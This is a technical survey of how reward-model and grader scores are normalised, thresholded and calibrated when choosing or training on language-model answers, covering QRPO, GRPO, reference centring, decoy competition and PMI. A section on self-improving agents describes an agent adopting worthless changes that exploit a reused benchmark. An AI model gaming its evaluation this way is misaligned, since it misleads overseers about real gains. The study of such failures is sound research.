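The exponential is steepest at the top of the ranking, where the log-sigmoid is nearly flat. Balashankar and colleagues derive their method by maximising wins under the same scores that pick the best answer, so they assume the ranking is right. Wang and colleagues want less weight at the top because a learned grader is unreliable there. When many of the top-ranked answers are decoys, the exponential reward pushes hardest towards them.

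In the experiments, the judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77 percent of the time. The method raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3 percent on helpfulness and up to 8 percent on summarisation compared with the best competing method. These tasks have no answer key, so the gains are in preference rather than correctness.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses quantiles to solve a different problem. In the penalised objective, an answer's new probability equals its probability under the reference policy times e^(R/β)/Z, where R is the reward. Z makes the probabilities sum to one and is the average of e^(R/β) over the reference policy's answers. If Z were known, a developer could compute how much more or less likely each answer should become and train the model to match. But rare answers with very high rewards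 dominate the average, so a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples for bell-curve rewards and β = 0.1. Direct preference optimization compares two answers so that Z cancels.

With quantile rewards, Z has an exact value because the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

Z = ∫ e^(u/β) du = β(e^(1/β) − 1),

with u running from 0 to 1. For β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. An answer at quantile 1 should therefore become e¹⁰/2,203, or 10, times as likely, and an answer at the median about 15 times less likely. The break-even point is at quantile 0.77. QRPO trains the model by regression, minimising the squared difference between the quantile minus β log Z and β times the log of the new probability divided by the old.

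QRPO's training target depends only on how an answer ranks among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. With β = 0.1, the target raises the probability of the top 23 percent of those answers on every prompt, even when all the answers are wrong.

Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt. Adding more references steadily helped when the training answers came from the reference policy. When the training answers came from a stronger model, one to three references were enough, because most of those answers outscored nearly all the references.

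On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of test cases passed, QRPO had an average pass rate of 32.7 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for direct preference optimization and 20.9 percent for the starting model. This result supports the training method, but it doesn't show how well the method works with a learned reward model that plausible wrong answers could fool. In chat, QRPO clearly beat the alternatives with one of the two starting models and roughly matched the best alternative with the other.

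### GRPO and the group as its own reference

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no separate set of reference answers. The model in training writes a group of G answers to a prompt, and each answer is compared with its own group. As Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, write it, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

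where ε is a tiny number, 10⁻⁶ in their case, that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. The reference policy is the current model, so the standard rises as the model improves.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, a correct answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct answers in its group. If the 100 candidates in the running example formed one group, each correct answer would get √(95/5), or 4.4, and each wrong one −0.23. In a group of eight, a correct answer gets 2.6 if it is the only one and 1 if there are four.

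An answer therefore gets the largest advantage when it passes and the rest of its group fails, but such an answer is also the most likely to be a false acceptance. Under the assumptions Rao and colleagues used for repeated attempts, with a false acceptance rate of 0.1, a lone pass among eight answers has a 44 percent chance of being wrong. If four of the eight pass, each has a 14 percent chance of being wrong.

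An answer can have a large advantage even when the update for the whole prompt is small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with k correct answers among G, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. For groups of eight, this is 0.33 with one correct answer and 0.5 with four. Without dividing by the spread, it would be 0.11 and 0.25. Dividing therefore raises the hard prompt's influence from 44 to 66 percent of the evenly split prompt's.

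Dividing by the spread creates another problem with reward model scores, because it discards the size of the differences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers in a group, only the sign of the difference remains. The higher-scoring answer gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether their scores differ by 0.01 or by 10.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. If the answers are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and dividing by that spread makes the noise look as large as a real difference in quality. Leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the trained model's answers when the scores came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference with exact rewards.

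Other results are less clear. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains a recommender whose reward can be the share of people who named the recommended item. If only one recommendation in a group matches a named item, dividing by the group's spread gives it the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named that item or all 40 did. The paper describes this calculation as a worst case. One training run with this reward diverged, but dividing by the spread helped in a later set-up that also controlled length.

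Shen and colleagues found an average benchmark score of 54.8 for GRPO and 52.9 for Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division but also changes how answer length counts. GDPO, which normalises the scores for each grading criterion separately before adding them up, scored 55.6. The language model that graded the answers in training also judged these benchmarks, so such small differences are weak evidence about correctness.

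The same experiments suggest how much normalising can achieve without new information. MatrixReward, which has a judge compare every pair of answers in a group on each criterion and then computes each answer's share of wins, averaged 63.0. When Shen and colleagues computed the shares from separate scores for each answer, the average fell to 57.9. The best method that used separate scores directly averaged 56.1. On these figures, converting separate scores into shares gained 1.8 points, and having the judge compare answers side by side gained about 5 more.

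Subtracting the group's average score also leaves each answer's own scoring error in place. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates the effect for normally distributed random errors. If the errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers, an answer one standard deviation better than its group of eight still gets a negative advantage about 14 percent of the time. A plausible wrong answer that the grader always overrates is worse, because its error doesn't average out over repeated groups.

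### When every answer in the group is wrong

With an exact check, eight wrong answers all get a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from their rewards. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model still affects the update. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same effect in safety training, where eight equally unsafe answers don't push the model away from unsafe answers. At the running example's base rate of 5 percent, 66 percent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. A common remedy is to discard groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong and sample other prompts instead.

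Another remedy replaces the group mean with a fixed standard. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, so training on a group of eight wrong answers makes all eight less likely. The paper proves that, on average, a small enough step of this kind raises the chance that at least one of the next eight answers is correct. A fixed standard works only if the grader's scores have a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

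A learned grader usually produces an update even when every answer in the group is wrong, and that update favours the highest-scoring answer. Suppose the grader gives seven wrong answers a score of 0.10 and an eighth wrong answer 0.11. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.6, the same as a perfect check would give the only correct answer in a group of eight. *CoRPO* (2025) states that, in general, a failed answer gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the group mean. According to the paper, this is likely to be common early in training and on difficult tasks, where most answers fail and the group mean is low.

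### What centring does to selection across prompts

When a developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps the best ones, centring changes which prompts the kept answers come from. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four human-rated answers each. Two small language models each wrote six reference answers to every prompt. To centre the scores, the researchers subtracted the mean score of these twelve answers from each rated answer's score. They then kept the top 30 percent of the pool, or 454 answers.

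The ranking of answers within each prompt stayed the same, but the kept answers were worse for all six reward models. Ratings in the table run from 0 to 4.

| Reward model | Change in average rating | Share of kept answers replaced | Average rating of answers removed | Average rating of answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.333 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.264 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 |
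| URM-8B | −0.150 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | −0.148 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 |
| ArmoRM-8B | −0.128 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | −0.066 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 |

The change in rating is the share replaced times the difference between the last two columns. For the first model, 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) gives −0.33. Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by this model's raw scores gave 3.27, a gain of 0.44. Centring therefore removed about three quarters of that gain.

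The loss arises because the prompt mean carried information about quality. Some prompts had four good answers and others four poor ones, and about 26 percent of the variation in human ratings lay between prompts. Prompts with higher average scores tended to have higher average ratings, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.58. Subtracting the mean removes this information, so the best of four poor answers can displace the third-best of four good ones. After centring, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 kept answers came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated answers.

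Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated that each grader could gain 0.36 to 0.48 points if it kept its own ranking within every prompt but took the ideal number of answers from each. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add only about 0.04 to 0.06 points. These limits use ratings from one person per answer, so they partly reflect chance in the ratings. Still, most of the room for improvement was in choosing between prompts, which centring makes worse.

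The result extends beyond helpfulness ratings. On the instruction-following test IFEval, centring lowered the share of kept answers that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. All six candidates passed on 218 of the 541 prompts, and all six failed on 54, so a method that favours answers for scoring above others to the same prompt is bound to make mistakes. In a test on news articles, centring reduced the key content in the kept summaries for five of the six models, though not always by more than chance could explain. Two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points on HelpSteer.

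Subtracting only a fraction of the reference mean did no better than using raw scores. When the researchers chose the fraction by testing on other prompts, the best choice was zero for almost every model. They also fitted formulas that used the reference mean as a separate input, and these showed no clear gain either.

### When the prompt mean is signal and when it is noise

Suppose that scores and quality use the same units, and that a prompt's mean score is the mean quality of its answers plus an unrelated offset. Raw scores include the offset as error. Centring the scores removes the offset, but it also removes real differences in mean quality between prompts. Raw scores therefore have the smaller error if mean quality varies more between prompts than the offset does, and centred scores do if it varies less.

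HelpSteer fits the first case. HelpSteer2, where human ratings barely differ between prompts, is closer to the second. The theory predicts that centring would do less harm there and might help, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested selection after reference centring on three other sets.

The size of the loss also depends on which model writes the references. For DPA-Mistral-7B, centring on six answers from Qwen3-1.7B lost 0.108 points, while centring on six from Phi-3.5-mini lost 0.022, which could be due to chance. A reference mean measures how well one model answers the prompt, in that model's style and at its usual length. The references from the two original models were two to three times as long as the rated answers, so a grader that scores longer answers higher would have overrated them, perhaps by more on some prompts than on others.

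Small reference sets add noise too. When the researchers centred each answer's score on one other rated answer to the same prompt, the loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points. With three answers, it was 0.14 to 0.21 points. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of references gives a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 points, so better estimates of the mean would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

For correctness, the prompt mean is often the most useful part of the score. Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt each have 100 candidate answers, 90 of them correct for the easy prompt and 5 for the hard one, and the grader ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Keeping the top 10 percent by quantile within each prompt selects ten answers from each, and five of the ten from the hard prompt are wrong. If the grader's raw scores were accurate probabilities of correctness, the top 20 answers overall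 would all be correct.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, make the same distinction when deciding how many answers to sample. They convert preference scores to quantiles so that the same penalty for waiting can be used on every task. For graders that measure correctness, they note that quantiles optimise performance relative to other answers to the same prompt, and that untransformed scores are better for maximising average accuracy. The highest-scoring of N answers has an average quantile of N/(N + 1) on every prompt, or 0.91 for ten answers, even if all ten are wrong.

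A set of answers with higher ratings may not be better training data, because the answers can come mostly from easy prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one small model on data selected with raw scores and another on data selected with centred scores. Each won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the original model. Since neither dataset clearly improved the model, the experiment can't show which selection method is better for training.

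## Reading a score against answers known to be right or wrong

When nearly every answer to a prompt is wrong, a high rank among unlabelled reference answers is weak evidence that an answer is correct. A developer with known wrong answers can check how often they score at least as high as the new answer. The scores of these wrong answers form a null distribution, and the share of them at or above the new answer's score is a p-value.

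If m of K known wrong answers score at least as high as the new answer, the usual estimate of the p-value is (m + 1)/(K + 1). For example, if 3 of 999 wrong answers do, the estimate is 4/1,000, or 0.4 percent. The added 1 stands for the new answer itself, which would be one more draw from the null distribution if it were wrong.

An answer with a low p-value can still be more likely wrong than correct. In the bell-curve version of the running example, wrong answers score 0 on average and correct ones score 1. About 1 percent of wrong answers and 9 percent of correct ones score above 2.33. Among the 100 candidates, we should expect about 0.95 wrong answers and 0.46 correct ones above that score, so an answer there is correct about a third of the time.

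The null distribution also has to suit the prompt. A new prompt has no labeled answers, so the wrong answers usually come from other prompts. But a Bradley-Terry grader can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt. If the new prompt's scores are one standard deviation higher than those of the other prompts, 9 percent of its wrong answers will pass a threshold meant to pass 1 percent.

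Subtracting the mean score of unlabelled answers removes the constant but creates another error. On an easy prompt, most answers are correct, which raises the mean and lowers the centred scores of wrong answers. With the same grader, a threshold that passes 1 percent of wrong answers on prompts where 90 percent of answers are correct would pass about 7 percent of wrong answers on a prompt where only 5 percent are correct.

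### A stricter test for the best of many

A score higher than those of 99 percent of wrong answers is weaker evidence of correctness when there are 95 wrong candidates. If their scores are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds that score is 1 − 0.99^95, or 62 percent. To keep this chance to 5 percent, each wrong candidate's chance of exceeding the threshold can be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/95), or 0.00054. The threshold must therefore be near the 99.95th percentile of wrong answers' scores. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 5 percent by 95, gives almost the same number and works even when the scores depend on each other.

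The stricter threshold also rejects more correct answers. The next table gives the probability that at least one of the five correct candidates passes, assuming the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads.

| Gap between means | Pairwise accuracy | Threshold at the 99th percentile | Threshold at the 99.95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 38% | 6% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% | 42% |
| 3 | 98% | 99.9% | 92% |

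With a gap of 1, a correct answer passes the strict threshold on 6 percent of prompts and a wrong one on 5 percent. The system returns nothing on most prompts, and its answers are wrong almost as often as they are right. Best-of-100 with the same grader finds a correct answer on 33 percent of prompts. The strict threshold is useful only with a much better grader.

It also takes a lot of labelled data. With 100 known wrong answers, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1 percent. Getting a p-value as low as 5 percent divided by 95 takes at least 1,899 wrong answers.

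Developers can instead build the null distribution from the highest-scoring wrong answer in each set of candidates. Etourneau and Burger (2022), in *Challenging targets or describing mismatches?*, explain why this matters when biologists identify peptides (short chains of amino acids). The search software usually keeps only the best match in a database, so the right comparison is with the best mismatch in the database, not a random one.

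For a language model, a developer could collect 95 wrong answers to each of 19 prompts and record the highest score for each prompt. A new winner that beats all 19 scores has a p-value of 1/20. This takes 1,805 wrong answers, almost as many as before, but it doesn't assume that the candidates for a prompt are independent. If a model repeats the same plausible mistake many times, the recorded high scores reflect that.

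### Target-decoy competition

A developer who collects answers to thousands of prompts, perhaps as training data, may tolerate a few wrong ones and aim to limit their share among the accepted answers. Statisticians call this share the false discovery proportion, and its average over repeated experiments the false discovery rate.

Biologists face the same problem with peptides. A mass spectrometer produces tens of thousands of spectra, and software looks for the peptide that best explains each one. Some of the best matches are wrong because the true peptide left too faint a trace. Luo, Ebadi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion*, describe the standard remedy, target-decoy competition:

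1. The software finds the best match for each spectrum in a database of real peptides, called targets.
2. It searches again in a database of decoys, made by reversing or shuffling each real peptide.
3. The match with the higher score wins, so each spectrum ends as a target win or a decoy win.
4. The software sorts all the winners by score and picks a cut-off. It reports the target wins above the cut-off and discards the decoy wins.

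Every decoy win is certainly an error, and the number of decoy wins is used to estimate the number of wrong target wins. Ebadi, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the FDP in competition-based control of the FDR*, give the rule for the cut-off. The software goes as far down the list as it can while

(decoy wins + 1) / target wins ≤ the chosen error rate.

Suppose the top 520 winners are 500 targets and 20 decoys. The estimated error rate is 21/500, or 4.2 percent, which meets a limit of 5 percent. If the next 40 winners are 30 targets and 10 decoys, the estimate rises to 31/530, or 5.8 percent, so the cut-off can't be set at 560 winners.

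The estimate assumes that a wrong target match is as likely to win as to lose against its decoy, regardless of the winning score or the results for other spectra. About 20 decoy wins then imply about 20 wrong target wins. The method needs only one decoy score per spectrum, whereas a p-value needs a whole null distribution.

The added 1 makes the guarantee exact, but it also sets a minimum list size. Even with no decoy wins, the list must contain at least 20 targets to meet a limit of 5 percent. If only five of a prompt's 100 candidates are correct, the method can't pick them out, because any list of 20 would contain at least 15 wrong answers. It suits candidates pooled from many prompts.

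The guarantee also covers only the average. In 900 tests on a mixture whose contents were known, Luo and colleagues set a limit of 5 percent and found an average error of 4.7 percent, but individual lists could go well above the limit. Their own method limits the chance that a list will do so. For 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of a list is wrong, the top 80 winners must include no decoys. If five or more of those 80 were wrong, the chance that every wrong one had beaten its decoy would be at most 1/2⁵, or about 3 percent.

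Ebadi and colleagues also show how to bound the error in a list after choosing it by the usual rule. For the list with 500 targets and 20 decoys, an earlier formula gives an upper limit of 94 wrong matches at 95 percent confidence. That is 19 percent of the list, compared with an estimate of 4.2 percent. Their bounds are usually tighter than the earlier formula's.

### Whether made-up decoys are hard enough

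To apply the method to a language model, a developer would pair each answer with a deliberately wrong answer to the same prompt and have the grader score both. The prompt adds the same constant to both scores, so it never affects which is higher. The constant would affect the order of the list, but the theory also allows sorting by the difference between the two scores, which cancels it.

The number of decoys must match the number of candidates. Suppose all 100 candidates for a prompt are wrong, and their scores follow the same distribution as the decoys' scores. The highest-scoring candidate beats a single decoy with probability 100/101, so decoy wins would rarely reveal the error. That candidate should instead be compared with the highest-scoring of 100 decoys. Peptide searches meet this condition because the decoy database is as large as the real one.

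Made-up errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, as Malik and colleagues found with reward models. If natural wrong answers therefore beat their decoys four times in five, 20 decoy wins would mean about 80 wrong answers among the 500, or 16 percent instead of the estimated 4.2 percent. A developer could check this by counting how often natural wrong answers beat their decoys on labelled prompts. The share should be close to half, including among the high-scoring pairs, since those fill the top of the list.

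Peptide researchers have similar doubts about their own decoys. Etourneau and Burger write that little is known about whether the equal-chance assumption holds, and they cite evidence that common ways of filtering the data can violate it. Methods of generating decoys differ in how they trade off unrealistic sequences against ones too similar to real peptides, and researchers don't agree on which method is best. Results also vary between random sets of decoys. For these reasons, Etourneau and Burger prefer methods that use a null distribution.

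### Fixed thresholds and repeated trials

The number of candidates isn't always known in advance. For example, an AI agent that tries to improve itself may propose changes to its own code for hundreds of rounds and test each one on the same benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies when such an agent adopts a change that doesn't really help.

They consider rules that adopt a change if its measured gain, divided by its standard error, exceeds a threshold. With K proposals in each of t rounds, the threshold has to grow roughly as √(2 log(tK)), even before the system has adopted anything. They prove, under certain conditions, that if the threshold stays below this level by a fixed factor, a worthless change can pass with probability approaching 1. Any fixed threshold eventually falls below the required level. For 200 rounds of eight proposals,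 the formula gives a threshold of 3.8. A 1 percent test uses 2.33 and would pass about 16 of 1,600 worthless changes.

After the system has adopted some changes, the threshold has to be even higher. Each decision to adopt or reject a change reveals information about the benchmark that later proposals can exploit. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, therefore divides a total error budget of 5 percent among all possible sequences of decisions. With eight proposals per round, each comparison in the first round gets an error allowance of 0.16 percent. By round 200, after three adopted changes, the allowance is about 10⁻¹⁷.

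In the experiment, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest types. Each method had 30 runs of 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 test examples throughout. The last column shows how many adopted changes brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples.

| Rule for adopting a change | Final improvement (percentage points) | Changes adopted per run | Adopted changes that did not help, all runs |
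|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if it scores higher | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Fixed 5 percent test | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5 percent divided by 1,600 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

The fixed test did better than the theorem might suggest, with only four bad changes in 30 runs. The theorem assumes a proposer that exploits the rule by submitting worthless changes, but an ordinary proposer also submits many that are clearly better or clearly worse. The 75 bad changes under the simplest rule did little harm, since that rule still had the highest final improvement in the table.

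The theorem concerns systems measured on a limited set of tasks, so it doesn't directly cover answers scored by a learned grader. A larger test set would not average out the grader's consistent errors.

### Thresholds from known correct answers

Sometimes correct answers are easier to collect than realistic wrong ones. Textbooks and competitions publish official solutions, and a developer can set a score threshold that most of them pass. This threshold limits false rejections, not false acceptances. It makes sense when an expert will read whatever passes and when missing a rare correct answer would be a serious problem.

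Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, apply this to mathematical proofs. They measure how many accepted proofs an expert must read for each correct one, which is one divided by the share of accepted proofs that are correct. If 5 percent of all the proofs are correct, a grader that accepts everything leaves the expert with 20 proofs to read for each correct one.

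The simplest grader in the comparison asks a language model 16 times whether the whole proof is valid and counts the votes to reject. OSVERIFY, the method Nie and colleagues propose, first splits the proof into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each, with the full proof still in view. The model then judges each possible error 16 times, voting on whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the most votes any single error receives.

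To set the thresholds, the researchers scored 100 official solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. They wanted 90 percent confidence that the grader would reject at most 5 percent of correct proofs, so they had it reject only proofs that scored above the 99th-lowest of the 100 scores. The 95th-lowest would not have given them that confidence, because the sample might be unusually easy. For a limit of 10 percent, they used the 95th-lowest.

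They then tested both graders on other Putnam problems, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the language model. The last column assumes a base rate of 5 percent.

| Limit on false rejections | Grader | Correct proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected | Proofs to read per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 | 20 |
| 5% | OSVERIFY | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 | 5.4 |
| 10% | Voting | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 | 14.7 |
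| 10% | OSVERIFY | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 | 4.8 |

Voting rejected nothing at the 5 percent limit because its threshold was 16 votes, the highest possible score. For at least two of the 100 official solutions, the judge must have wrongly chosen to reject in all 16 votes. No threshold could keep those two while rejecting other proofs with 16 votes.

The contrast between 0 and 45 overstates the difference between the graders, since it depends on a tie at the maximum. When Nie and colleagues chose the best threshold on the test proofs, voting rejected 38 percent of the wrong proofs and OSVERIFY rejected 70 percent, at the same 5 percent limit. Those figures are somewhat optimistic for both graders, but they give a better idea of the gap. Extra votes didn't close the gap; in a separate calculation, voting rejected 41.4 percent of the wrong proofs with 16 votes and 39.7 percent with 64.

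Another weakness of the Putnam test is that all the correct proofs are official solutions, while language models wrote all the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped the graders. A threshold that keeps 95 percent of official solutions might reject more than 5 percent of correct proofs written by a language model. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the correct and the wrong solutions, voting rejected 69 percent of the wrong ones and OSVERIFY rejected 85 percent. That gap is smaller than on the Putnam test but still substantial. However, the comparison includes only 37 correct solutions, and the researchers again chose the thresholds using the test set.

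A threshold set this way doesn't depend on the base rate, because it rejects the same share of correct proofs whether they are common or rare. But when correct proofs are rarer, the expert has to read more proofs to find each one. If only 1 percent of the proofs were correct, the expert would read about 24 for each correct one with OSVERIFY at the 5 percent limit.

### Converting scores to probabilities

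With labels for both correct and wrong answers, a developer can convert each score to a probability. A grader is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. A common method is Platt scaling, which uses

probability = sigmoid(a × score + b)

and fits the numbers a and b to labelled answers. With a positive a, this doesn't change which candidate best-of-N picks, but it can help a system decide whether to return the winner or how many more samples to draw.

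*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies Platt scaling to the difference between two answers' scores. It fits the two parameters, a and b, on half of the pairs in one part of RM-Bench and tests the result on the rest. It reports that accuracy rises with the difference, so a larger difference is stronger evidence that the grader has chosen the right answer. Differences are easier to calibrate than single scores because any arbitrary constant added to both scores cancels out. But a confidence of 0.9 here means only that the higher-scoring answer is probably the better of the two, and both could still be wrong.

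In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) calibrate step graders, which often overestimate the chance of success. They trained a small network that uses the grader's internal state to predict how often the answering model would reach the correct answer from a partial solution. The network predicts a range of likely values as well as an average, so a developer can choose a cautious estimate.

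Such estimates can determine how many samples to draw. If each sample is correct with probability p, reaching at least one correct answer with probability C takes log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) samples. For p = 0.05 and C = 0.99, that is 90 samples. If a grader overestimates p as 0.2, the formula gives only 21 samples, which have a 66 percent chance of including a correct answer.

Ma and colleagues trained the network on problems from MATH-500 and tested it on other MATH-500 problems and on the harder AIME competition. For step graders that already ranked solutions well, calibration improved substantially on both. Adaptive sampling was also generally more accurate than with the raw scores. An older calibration method was less reliable on the hard problems. With one answering model, accuracy on AIME dropped sharply under the older method when the researchers used optimistic estimates of success, but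 declined more gradually under the new one.

A change in the base rate can still make calibrated probabilities wrong. For the grader in the running example, the exact formula is

probability correct = sigmoid(score − 0.5 + log(p/(1 − p))).

Suppose a developer calibrates a reward model's scores on problems where half the answers are correct, and a score of 2.5 becomes a probability of 88 percent. If only 5 percent of answers are correct on a new set of problems, the same score should become 28 percent. The developer can easily correct the error if they know the new base rate, because only the intercept b changes, but they usually don't know the base rate for a single new prompt.

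Changing the answering model can cause an error that this correction doesn't fix. Suppose the new model's wrong answers are more convincing and score 0.5 higher on average, while its correct answers score the same as before. At a base rate of 5 percent, an answer scoring 2.5 now has an 11 percent chance of being correct, down from 28 percent. The best value of a also drops from 1 to 0.5, but the correction adjusts only b. For step graders, the target changes too, because the chance of success from a given step depends on which model finishes the solution. Ma and colleagues therefore collect their calibration data from the model that will answer the questions.

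Calibration data also contain few of the high-scoring answers that best-of-N tends to select. Among 1,000 labelled answers, only ten are in the top 1 percent of scores, where the answer selected by best-of-100 usually falls. A developer could instead run best-of-100 on several hundred prompts, label only the selected answer for each, and fit the formula to those answers. The prompts must be about as hard as those the system will face.

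## Removing the score an answer earns without its prompt

Calibration and the single-grader normalisations described so far can't lower the rank of a decoy that scores highest because it is long, fluent or full of common phrases. Lowering its rank requires a baseline that differs between candidates.

One such baseline is the answer-only score, which a grader gives an answer when the prompt is missing or replaced with a neutral one. Subtracting it from the ordinary score leaves the part that depends on the prompt. Suppose a grader scores two candidates as follows.

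| Candidate | Score with its prompt | Score with a neutral prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Long, polished decoy | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

Best-of-N picks the decoy when it ranks answers by raw score, but the correct answer when it ranks them by the difference. Subtracting only part of the answer-only score can be enough. Here, any fraction above 43 percent puts the correct answer first.

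A Bradley-Terry score includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The neutral prompt's constant is the same for both candidates, so subtracting their scores under that prompt doesn't let it affect their order. The real prompt's constant remains in the resulting differences, so they are no easier to compare across prompts than raw scores.

### Scoring by the model's own probabilities

The best-known version of this subtraction uses a language model's probabilities instead of a reward model's scores. A program can answer a multiple-choice question by picking the option to which a language model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) explain in *Surface Form Competition* how this can go wrong. In one example, a man wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath,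 a cup and a puddle. The model spreads its probability over all possible texts, so "bathtub" may get much of it despite not being an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and a more common wrong option can be picked instead.

Holtzman and colleagues instead score each option by

log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | neutral prompt),

which they call domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). It measures how much more likely the question makes the answer. The neutral prompt is a short text that suits the type of task, usually the end of the real prompt. For "The bar closed because", it is just "because".

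By Bayes' rule, P(answer | prompt)/P(answer) equals P(prompt | answer)/P(prompt). P(prompt) is the same for every option, so PMI favours the answer that makes the prompt most likely. In one example, where the options were reasons the bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second 55 times less likely. When the researchers put the reason first and scored "the bar closed", the log-probability was about −12 for both reasons.

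The table shows accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model on six of the 16 test sets.

| Test | Highest probability | Highest average log-probability per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

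Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, PMI had the best or joint best accuracy on between 62.5 and 87 percent of the test sets.

The evidence that competition between wordings explains these gains is weaker. Holtzman and colleagues removed the competition by reversing the COPA questions so that every option led to the same continuation. Raw probability scored higher on the reversed questions than on the originals for only four of the eight models. For the largest model, it scored 83.6 percent on the reversed questions and 85.2 percent on the originals, where PMI scored 89.2 percent. The researchers suggest that the original questions have more natural phrasing.

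PMI later became a standard option for testing language models. *OLMES* (2024), an evaluation standard, lists it alongside raw log-probability and division by the number of tokens or characters. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses it on three tests, with "Answer:" as the neutral prompt.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring rules on 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, at several points in their training, and preferred dividing by the number of characters to using PMI. PMI won 66 percent of its comparisons on how clearly scores stood apart from chance, but only 18 percent on how steadily they rose during training. For three larger models, it won only 17 percent of the comparisons on separation from chance. These measures concern how well a test tracks training, so they don't show which rule picks more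 correct answers.

*RLPR* (2025) uses a similar subtraction to train reasoning. The reward is the probability of a known correct answer after the model's reasoning, minus its probability without any reasoning, with negative values set to zero. But like centring, this subtraction can't reorder the attempts at a problem, because the subtracted term is the same for all of them.

### When the common answer is right

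PMI penalises a correct answer for being common. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is "2", which has a probability of 0.60 after the problem and 0.10 after the neutral prompt. A wrong answer, "17/23", has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001. The PMI scores are log 6, or 1.8, for the correct answer and log 20, or 3.0, for the wrong one. PMI therefore ranks the wrong answer higher, even though it is 30 times less likely after the problem.

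ARC Easy shows this effect. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of its correct answers are stock phrases, such as a textbook account of how clouds form, and PMI scored 10 points lower than raw probability. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports nearly the same drop, from 71.6 to 61.2 percent, for a model with about a billion parameters.

HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of a passage, has a different problem. A language model wrote the wrong continuations, and many are odd even when read alone. Their low probability without the passage is evidence that they are wrong, but PMI subtracts this evidence.

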